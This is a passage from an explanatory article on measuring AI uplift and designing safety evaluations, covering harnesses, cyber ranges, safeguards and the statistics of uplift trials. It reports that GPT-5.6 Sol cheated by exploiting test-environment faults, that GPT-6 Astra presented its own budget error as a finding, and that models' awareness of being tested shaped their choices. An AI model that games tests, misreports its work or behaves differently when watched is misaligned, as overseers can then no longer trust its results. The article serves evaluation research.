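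Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that displays a project's tasks. The formulas already reduce the value of extra code, but only if people divide their time sensibly. Someone who writes more code because it has become fun could raise M without producing much more research.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The argument makes a substantial uplift plausible, but the corrected estimates are too close to 2 for that threshold to be reliable. The threshold could also be too low, because the fourth step excludes any help with planning, writing or analysis.

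Agent transcripts show the work in more detail than line counts do. In a February 2026 project described in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether they could put an upper bound on the productivity gain. A transcript shows what someone asked for and what the agent did, but not how long the task would have taken by hand, which has to be estimated.

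Transcripts can give only an upper bound on overall speedup, mainly because they leave out the work people did themselves. If agents triple the speed of tasks that would have taken 40% of someone's working time by hand, the person's overall speed rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/3), or about 1.4. The gap between these two figures widens further when people take on tasks only because they have an agent.

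### The pace of model improvement at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR looked at whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, rather than adding up time saved on tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

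The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

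Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't properly check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

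The assessment measures an organisation's output, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how fast each person works. Researchers could work three times as fast and still train models at the old pace if they all had to wait for the same computers. Or one AI-assisted discovery about training could improve every later model even if most staff worked no faster. The assessment compares Anthropic with its own past because there is no version of the company that works without AI.

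A rough calculation shows the gap between an organisation's speedup and the uplift in individual labour. If AI caused 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. Kwa cites a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt that research speed grows in proportion to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a factor of 1.6 requires a labour uplift of about 2.4, which is close to Kwa's estimate. But the same calculation for METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives uplifts from 1.1 to 3.9. The agreement therefore only weakly supports Kwa's estimate, especially as the exponents and the 80% are guesses.

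Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, perhaps less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores assumes that research without clear answers will speed up in the same way.

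### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on that less clearly defined kind of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. (This is Kelly Hong, not the Hong who led the laboratory trial.) They graded the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Because Epoch chose the tasks and had every model work without human help, people's choice of mode could not bias the comparison.

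In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%, but all of their outputs would have needed revision or been rejected. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but a model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete the task.

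In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models. The missing items also tended to be harder. In paired mode, someone who knew the field could correct this mistake quickly if they noticed it.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. A high place on the index therefore doesn't mean a model can take over these tasks. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the models might be closer to other employers' standards or further from them.

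The result also partly reflects how Epoch maintains the test. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

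## Which setting a safety evaluation should use

Epoch knew which jobs it wanted done, so it could test models under the conditions of those jobs. Safety testers don't know which tools a future attacker will have or how long that person will keep trying, so they have to guess which harness, budget and mode to use. Their choice can determine whether a model counts as dangerous. Some testers want the strongest setting available. Others want the setting in which the model will be released to customers, or the one that best fits the particular attackers they are worried about.

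### The strongest setting available

A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may be due to the harness, the prompt or a small budget. To rule out a danger, evaluators need failures that they can attribute to the model itself, so they have to switch off refusals, try several good harnesses and raise the budget until the score stops rising. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the 2025 policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards, takes this approach, calling for the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

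The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR should test Claude Code and Codex because such harnesses brought much of the improvement programmers saw between April and December 2025. METR's own comparison found no significant advantage for either product, so they are a weak example. The post's general argument about harnesses still holds, because other models have scored tens of points lower in a harness that did not suit them.

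No harness is strongest for everything. Mistral, for example, did better with file tools on one coding benchmark and without them on another. Testers who take this approach therefore have to run several harnesses and keep the best score, which costs more and makes the result depend partly on luck.

The budget also has no natural limit. With enough time, a team could write a harness that did most of a dangerous task in ordinary code, so that even a much weaker model would succeed. Testing at full strength therefore tends to overstate what people will do with a model. But it can also understate the danger if the model runs alone in the test and a skilled person would have corrected its mistakes.

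### The product as customers get it

People who prefer realistic settings point out that harm comes through products, and products differ from bare models. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5's score on those tasks would badly overstate what a Fable 5 customer can do. The UK government is also interested in real use, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes its work on testing frontier models in its own cyber defence.

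Realism may also matter because models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this awareness shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Those audits measure conduct, not ability, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The figure is therefore a reason to make tests more lifelike, but not evidence that capability scores are too low.

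The main objection to testing products as sold is that a deployment can change suddenly. Suppose one model succeeds at a harmful task 80% of the time without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 99% of attempts. A second model succeeds 8% of the time without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 90%. Tested as sold, both succeed 0.8% of the time. If someone bypasses the safeguards, the rate rises to 80% for the first and 8% for the second.

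McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *STREAM (ChemBio)* about developers who publish results only for models with safeguards in place. Thieves might also copy the model, and the developer's staff may use it with fewer restrictions. A test of the product is accurate for its current form but understates the danger once any of these things happens.

### The people feared

Anthropic defines its biology thresholds by who gets help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two of them:

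- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon.
- It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new one.

Testers cannot answer either question by choosing a harness and budget alone, because both answers also depend on what the people using the AI could already do. They have to recruit participants with similar skill, money and patience to those people, and compare them with a similar group that has no AI.

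Skill includes both knowledge of the subject and knowledge of how to use a model. One Anthropic exercise tried to supply the second by pairing five PhD biologists with experts in language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a trial of biologists who are new to AI could greatly underestimate what the same biologists would achieve with a language model expert's help.

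Critics of this approach can fairly say that testers never recruit the people they fear. Volunteers have less motive to persist, and a trial measures typical participants when the danger may come from an unusual one. If one person in a thousand could succeed with a model's help, a trial that gives 100 people the model has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. A trial can also overstate the risk if the volunteers are better educated than the group in question, and a reassuring result for novices can't be applied to experts.

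### A network with nobody defending it

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy had no such path and followed many of the practices that defenders recommend.

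| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are very unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would manage that less than 5% of the time. The result therefore shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise a hardened network of this kind without human help, finding routes that nobody planted. The cost also matters when considering potential attackers, because almost any individual could afford $168. According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability.

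The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't reflect what customers can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the model extra access, so the runs can't show whether it would have succeeded without that access.

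Nobody was watching the network, either. AISI has said that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. If defenders had, for example, a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, a 15.4-hour run would escape them 45% of the time. With a 20% chance per hour, that run would escape 3% of the time, and the fastest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes, about 31% of the time. No one has measured the real rate for these models, and a model with information about the defenders might act more stealthily.

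All three features made the task easier, which is a flaw in a forecast of real attacks but much less of one in a test meant to catch dangerous ability early. The setting is therefore suitable for deciding whether OpenAI needs strong cyber safeguards, but not for claiming that GPT-6.2 Astra would get into a company with a competent security team.

### Ten business days

Outside testers often cannot reach the strongest setting because they run out of time. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and used five tasks to assess whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that this work did not check the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

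METR (2026) had the same ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and could also read the model's reasoning. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and used its own tests as a supplement. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reports having API access and some information from Anthropic. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot.

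For comparison, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The blogger miclchen quotes that figure and a similar one from AEF-1, a 2025 standard, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. miclchen also reports that Apollo, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

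A short access period limits testers more when tasks are long. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study of open-ended research worked for six days on each paper. A tester with two weeks of access could fit in only two such runs in sequence, which would leave one chance to correct a harness fault discovered in the first. Running many copies in parallel would give more data but no more time to learn from a mistake.

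### Why measurement is getting harder

More time would not solve everything. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR's other work from that year shows several causes.

Testers can rule out an ability only with tasks that the model fails. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but they did not provide one. METR would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to use. It still judged the model unlikely to automate multi-week research projects reliably, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

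A time horizon is also imprecise when a model fails too few tasks, because the fitted curve needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Understanding AI notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

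When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct harness, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested that way. The model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. Its estimated capability depends greatly on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
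| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have completed the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also thinks the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two harnesses could produce different horizons even if they helped the model equally when it didn't cheat.

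Tasks that call for judgement are harder still to grade. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. People have to grade such work by hand, so repeating the test in every harness takes a lot of labor.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose a setting

Anthropic uses different settings for different thresholds. For known biological weapons, it runs automated tests and flags any score above a preset level. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.22. Refusals would have lowered several of these scores, so Anthropic took some from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot trained without the usual safeguards.

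Anthropic found that that snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed, and suspects that it had worse scientific judgement than the final model. Removing safeguards can therefore introduce its own small elicitation gap.

The budgets are also well below what a full-strength test would use. In a test of designing RNA sequences, each model had one million tokens and two hours for running tools, roughly matching the two to three hours that human participants had. This allows a fair comparison with people but is a poor way to find an upper limit, because AISI saw gains on cyber tasks continue up to 100 million tokens.

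For the CB-2 decision, exercises with people matter more. Biology experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved them a meaningful amount of time, and no expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others kept the errors in their work. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach CB-2 because of its weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and other faults. Better harnesses and prompts reduced some of these faults, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

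*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise in which teams had 16 hours with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. If 16 hours is two working days, that implies a speed-up of about 7.5 times, but the figure rests on the graders' guess rather than a comparison with a group that had no AI. The teams also reported significant problems with the products and tools. The harness may therefore account for some of the shortfall, and fixing it could raise uplift without a better model.

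Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed that threshold. He also doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic uses uplift trials as evidence for a judgement, not as a test with a fixed cutoff score, and may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier.

Anthropic judges whether AI could automate its research mainly by evidence from deployment inside the company. Recent models have passed the best human scores on many of its automated research tasks, so it no longer gives those tests much weight. It relies instead on how far the model falls short of its staff in daily use and on whether AI has doubled the speed of the company's overall progress. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's verdict for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that progress at the company had sped up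 about 1.9 times.

OpenAI's practice with outside testers follows its framework. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. The guide makes testers less likely to underestimate the model because they set it up badly. It also steers them towards OpenAI's own harness, which may not be the best one for every dangerous task. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

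### How a pass expires

A model's users can get better tools even if its weights stay the same. Lin and colleagues' automatically improved harness raised GPT-5.4's score by 7 points on the tasks used to improve the harness, without retraining the model. Tokens also get cheaper, so the same money buys more of them.

Users accumulate experience too. In a variant of the RNA test, Anthropic gave each model eight scored reports from an older model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. It also had 24 hours and two million tokens instead of two hours and one million, so the reports may not explain all of the improvement. But anyone who keeps records of failed attempts can give a model the same kind of help a year after its release.

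A rough formula shows how long a reassuring result might last. Let θ be the score at which testers would worry, S the measured score, g the elicitation gap at the time of the test and r the gain per month from better harnesses. The result holds for about

t = (θ − S − g) / r.

With invented values of 60, 40, 8 and 1.5 points, the formula gives eight months. If the real gap was 14 points instead of 8, it gives only four. Nobody knows g or r well for dangerous tasks, and progress may come in jumps, so the formula is more useful for showing why a margin matters than for setting a date.

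Testers can build in a margin by acting well before a score reaches the level they fear. Anthropic, for example, applies safeguards to its recent models as if they had CB-1 capabilities, although it finds the question hard to settle. It also gives Mythos 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than weaker models get, even though it judges the model to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" in cybersecurity. The drawback of wider margins is that the classifiers also block some harmless work.

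The other remedy is to test again, either on a schedule or after a change. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had built up. Anthropic now publishes a system card for each release and regular risk reports that cover all its models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broad assessments of developers in 2026, from February to March and from August to October, alongside METR's tests of single models.

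Testing twice a year may be too slow at the frontier. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Over six months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the older rate and 2.4 at the newer one. These rates compare successive models, so they show how soon testers need to look at new releases, not how quickly one model's result becomes outdated.

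A fixed schedule could also miss a sudden change. A new harness, a large price cut, a way around the safeguards and the release of a model's weights are good reasons to test ahead of schedule. Releasing the weights is permanent, because a developer can't restore safeguards on copies that other people hold.

### Disclosing the harness

No one can tell whether a result is out of date without knowing how the testers obtained it. In their May 2026 position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not a valid way to compare models unless testers name the harness. They accept two designs. In a locked-harness comparison, every model runs in the same specified harness. In a factorial comparison, testers run every model in every harness and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the harness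 and the interaction between them.

An evaluation with a locked harness needs fewer runs and is good for tracking progress, but it can miss a dangerous ability in a model that the harness doesn't suit. A grid reveals such abilities, but testing four models in five harnesses takes 20 sets of runs.

Zhang and colleagues use "harness variance" for both the variance of the harness averages and the variance of a single model's scores across harnesses. Suppose model A scores 70 in one harness and 50 in another, and model B scores 50 and 70. Each harness averages 60, so the variance of the averages is zero, but each model's own scores have a variance of 100. A reader who saw only the zero would conclude that the harness didn't matter. For safety, each model's highest score is the most important entry in the grid.

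STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts, covers a different kind of report. It applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and asks developers for three things about elicitation:

- the exact version of the model they tested
- which safeguards were active, and how they adapted the test to them
- the elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail.

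Other items cover what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how many times the testers ran the test, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. A clear answer to the first of these would address much of Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2. If details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body that can vouch for them publicly.

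STREAM measures how well developers report a test, not how good the test was. A developer could describe a weak harness perfectly and earn full marks for it. Its criteria also don't include an expiry date, though they do include predictions about near-term performance. A report that named the harness and budget and said which changes would prompt a new test would let readers judge when to stop relying on it.

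### Settings for common safety questions

| Safety question | Setting that answers it | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Can testers rule out a dangerous ability? | Safeguards off, several strong harnesses, a budget raised until scores level off, and tasks hard enough to fail | Overstates what most people will do |
| How dangerous is the product now? | The released version in its usual harness, with testers trying to get round the safeguards | Understates the danger if safeguards fail or the product changes |
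| How much does the model help a particular group? | People with that group's skill, money and patience, compared with similar people without AI | Wrong in either direction if the volunteers don't match the group |
| Could the model break into a well-defended network? | A range with active defenders, alerts and realistic starting access | Depends on how good the defenders are |
| Is AI speeding up research inside a developer? | The developer's own staff, tools and output, followed over time | Confuses AI's effect with other causes |
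| Is one model more capable than another? | The same harnesses and budget for both, with more than one harness if possible | Favours whichever model suits the chosen harness |
| Does an old result still hold? | The same model and tasks with current harnesses, prices and known ways round the safeguards | Misses improvements that testers haven't found |

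## Designing an uplift trial when the mode matters

The result of an uplift trial holds only for the mode that people in it used. Suppose that people with different kinds of help attempt the same difficult task, with these invented results:

| Way of working | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaided, with only the internet | 10% |
| Chat mode | 20% |
| Paired mode, steering an agent | 35% |
| Agent alone, with no person | 30% |

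People who use the model through chat succeed twice as often as people without AI, and people who steer the agent succeed 3.5 times as often. Even a large trial would miss the agent's effect if it tested only chat.

The choice of harness and mode matters most when a safety decision depends on a ratio. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts' protocol scores in Anthropic's trials were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The threshold, set in advance, was 2. When results are that close, a better harness or a different mode could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

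### Three effects a trial could estimate

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure its estimand. An uplift trial could reasonably aim for any of three:

- **The effect of offering AI.** This compares everyone who was offered AI with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. Suppose people can open either a chat window or the agent, and 70% chat, 20% steer the agent and 10% use neither. If the three groups are otherwise alike, 22% succeed (0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.1 × 10), a gain of 12 points.
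- **The effect of using AI in a set mode.** This is 10 points for chat and 25 for the steered agent.
- **The effect of the best mode a person could learn.** This is also 25 points if the steered agent suits everyone best, but it could be larger. Suppose half the people would succeed 30% of the time by chat and 20% with the agent, and the other half 10% and 50%. The averages are still 20% and 35%, but if everyone used the mode that suited them, 40% would succeed.

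The first estimand suits a company that wants to know what will happen when it releases a product next month. The third is closer to what a safety team needs to rule out a danger. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials. One complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they would do after a few years of practice.

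If a trial offers a single mode and some people ignore it, researchers can estimate the effect of use from the effect of the offer:

effect of use = effect of offer ÷ share of people who used it.

If using the agent raises success by 25 points and 60% of those offered it use it, the offer raises average success by 15 points. Dividing 15 by 0.6 recovers the 25-point effect. This works only if nobody in the comparison group uses the agent and the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it. The estimate applies only to the kind of people who take up the offer.

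The second condition failed in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), one of the few studies to vary the mode while keeping the model fixed. In the experiment, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. In each game, all three players could use Gemini 2.5 Flash in one of three modes. An "Advisor" suggested moves that the player could edit, a "Coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "Delegate" made the move itself.

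Access to the Delegate raised a player's gains by 0.028 on a scale where 1 is the most a player could gain. About 65% of players used it, and adjusting for that gives an effect of 0.043. But a player who never delegated could still benefit from the better offers that other players' agents made, so the adjusted figure mixes this benefit with the effect of delegating, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison groups without AI came from an earlier study, so only the comparisons between modes were randomised.

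People may not prefer the mode that helps them most. In this experiment, 44% of players chose the Advisor as the mode they would use again and 19% chose the Delegate, although the Delegate had the largest estimated benefit. The time limit may explain part of the Delegate's advantage. Players had 60 seconds per turn and spent about 10 of them waiting for the model, which left less time to review the Advisor's suggestions.

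### Comparing people by the mode they chose

When a trial gives its AI group both chat and an agent, researchers can't reliably compare the two modes by looking up who used which. Random assignment made the AI group similar to the comparison group, but people in the AI group then chose their own mode, so chat users and agent users may have differed from the start.

Suppose half the participants in the invented trial can program. Programmers succeed 30% of the time by chat and 45% with the steered agent, while the others succeed 10% and 25% of the time. The agent is 15 points better for both, and the averages are still 20% and 35%. The comparison of users depends on who chooses what:

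| Who chooses the agent | Chat users who succeed | Agent users who succeed | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of programmers, 20% of others | 14% | 41% | 27 points |
| 20% of programmers, 80% of others | 26% | 29% | 3 points |

Recording programming skill before the trial would fix this only if nothing else influenced which mode participants chose, so the reliable solution is to assign the mode at random too.

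The same problem arises within a single mode. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) separates the effect of assigning someone to a kind of chatbot from the effects of a particular message or of the whole exchange. Only the assignment is random. Later messages depend on what the person wrote, so if people who asked more follow-up questions did better, that would not show that the questions helped.

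### A strong agent and a difficult physical step

Testing the strongest mode can lead to the opposite mistake, an overestimate, if the test covers only part of the job. Suppose another task has a digital step, such as designing a piece of DNA, and a physical step in the laboratory. An agent gets the design right 80% of the time, and a novice with a correct design completes the laboratory work 15% of the time, so the whole job succeeds 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of the time. An agent that always got the design right would raise this only to 15%.

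Someone who saw only the 80% would greatly overestimate the danger, but the agent could still matter a lot. If novices alone got the design right 20% of the time, they would complete the whole job 3% of the time. The agent would then raise their success rate to 12%, which is four times as high but only 9 percentage points more. A trial should therefore report both the ratio and the difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a laboratory task so that people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. In this example, researchers would give a correct design to everyone whose own design was wrong, so that all participants could attempt the laboratory step. This would give a much better estimate of the 15%. However, multiplying the two rates assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the other, so some participants should also do the whole job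 without this help.

### How many people each comparison needs

For a trial that compares two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 10% against 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 196 people per group.

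The last column of the table uses a stricter 0.5% significance level, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new claims about AI's effects.

| Comparison | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided (10%) and chat (20%) | 196 | 333 |
| Unaided (10%) and steered agent (35%) | 40 | 68 |
| Chat (20%) and steered agent (35%) | 135 | 229 |
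| Agent alone (30%) and steered agent (35%) | 1,374 | 2,330 |

Many trials are too small to reliably detect the effect of chat in this example. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, a trial has about a 32% chance of detecting the doubling from chat and a 91% chance of detecting the steered agent's effect. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that studies of biological uplift are often even smaller.

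A tester who only wants to know whether the best mode helps needs just 80 people in total, but has to know which mode is best before the trial starts. Picking the best-performing mode from several small groups would exaggerate its effect, so it is safer to choose the mode in a pilot and then test it on new people.

Comparing all three ways of working takes many more people. Three equal groups of 196 make 588. The steered-agent group can shrink to 111 and keep the 80% power, which brings the total to 503. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of online shopping assistants, allocated people by similar reasoning. On most sites, 20% of visitors got no assistant and each of two AI agents served 40%, because the researchers expected the difference between the agents to be the smallest effect.

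Making several comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. The simplest correction for three comparisons divides the 5% significance level by three, which raises the required sample from 196 to about 262 per group. In Zhu and colleagues' study, access to the Delegate improved results for whole groups with a p-value of 0.033, but a related correction raised this to 0.10, which is not significant.

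According to the guidelines, detecting whether a mode helps some people more than others takes about four times the sample needed to detect its main effect. With two equal subgroups, each subgroup's estimate uses half the people, so it has twice the variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The factor of four applies if the difference between subgroups is as large as the main effect, and smaller differences require even more people.

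The formula also depends on a good estimate of the unaided success rate. Hong and colleagues expected success rates that required about 70 people per group, and they recruited enough to meet that requirement. But novices succeeded far less often than expected, and detecting a doubling of the odds from the actual unaided rate would take about 400 people per group. The researchers attribute the low success rates to tasks that were much harder for novices than their experts and pilot tests had suggested, and they recommend larger pilots or more time for participants.

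### Baselines, training and fixed tasks

A model-alone baseline is usually the cheapest addition to a trial. In the invented example, the agent alone succeeds 30% of the time and chat users only 20%, so the baseline would show researchers that chat users were missing out on much of what the model could do. The agent needs the same materials, time limit and grading as the people, which was not always the case in the novice study by Zhang and colleagues.

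The baseline is less useful for showing that people add something to the agent. Even if unlimited agent runs established the agent's 30% exactly, a trial would need about 714 people steering the agent to distinguish their 35% from it. An agent also can't attempt the physical part of a task without a robot.

Training participants brings a trial closer to measuring the best mode a person could learn. If half the participants in the paired group never learned to steer the agent and did no better than chat users, the group's success rate would be 27.5% instead of 35%. Researchers can train participants until they meet a set standard, such as completing two practice tasks with the agent.

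If researchers train only the AI group and drop those who fail the test, that group loses its weakest members and the comparison group doesn't. It is better to train and test everyone first, then randomise those who pass. This takes longer, and the result applies only to people who can pass. It also teaches the comparison group to use a tool they then aren't allowed to use, so researchers have to watch for cheating.

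Fixed tasks prevent people from holding back the work they most want AI for, as many did in METR's second trial of software developers. A participant in the first trial writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he also withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. However, researchers choose the fixed tasks, and their choice can favour one mode. A short puzzle with all the information on one page suits chat, while a large codebase with automatic tests suits an agent.

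### Assigning people or tasks

Researchers can assign each person to one mode for the whole trial or assign a mode to each task. Assigning by task lets people serve as their own comparison, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill. But work on one task can then affect work on another, which was Recht's objection to METR's first trial.

Assigning by person avoids most of this but needs more participants, because several tasks by the same person provide less information than the same number by different people. With k tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's results, the number of tasks has to grow by a factor of

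1 + (k − 1)ρ.

If each person does four tasks and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1.9. Comparing unaided work with chat then takes about 372 tasks per group instead of 196, so each group needs about 93 people.

Companies can assign by person on a much larger scale. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent on suitable chats and 345 worked without it. Together they handled 680,676 chats, or about 1,050 each. If ρ were only 0.05, those chats would provide as much information as about 12,700 independent ones, which is still plenty but less than one-fiftieth of the raw count.

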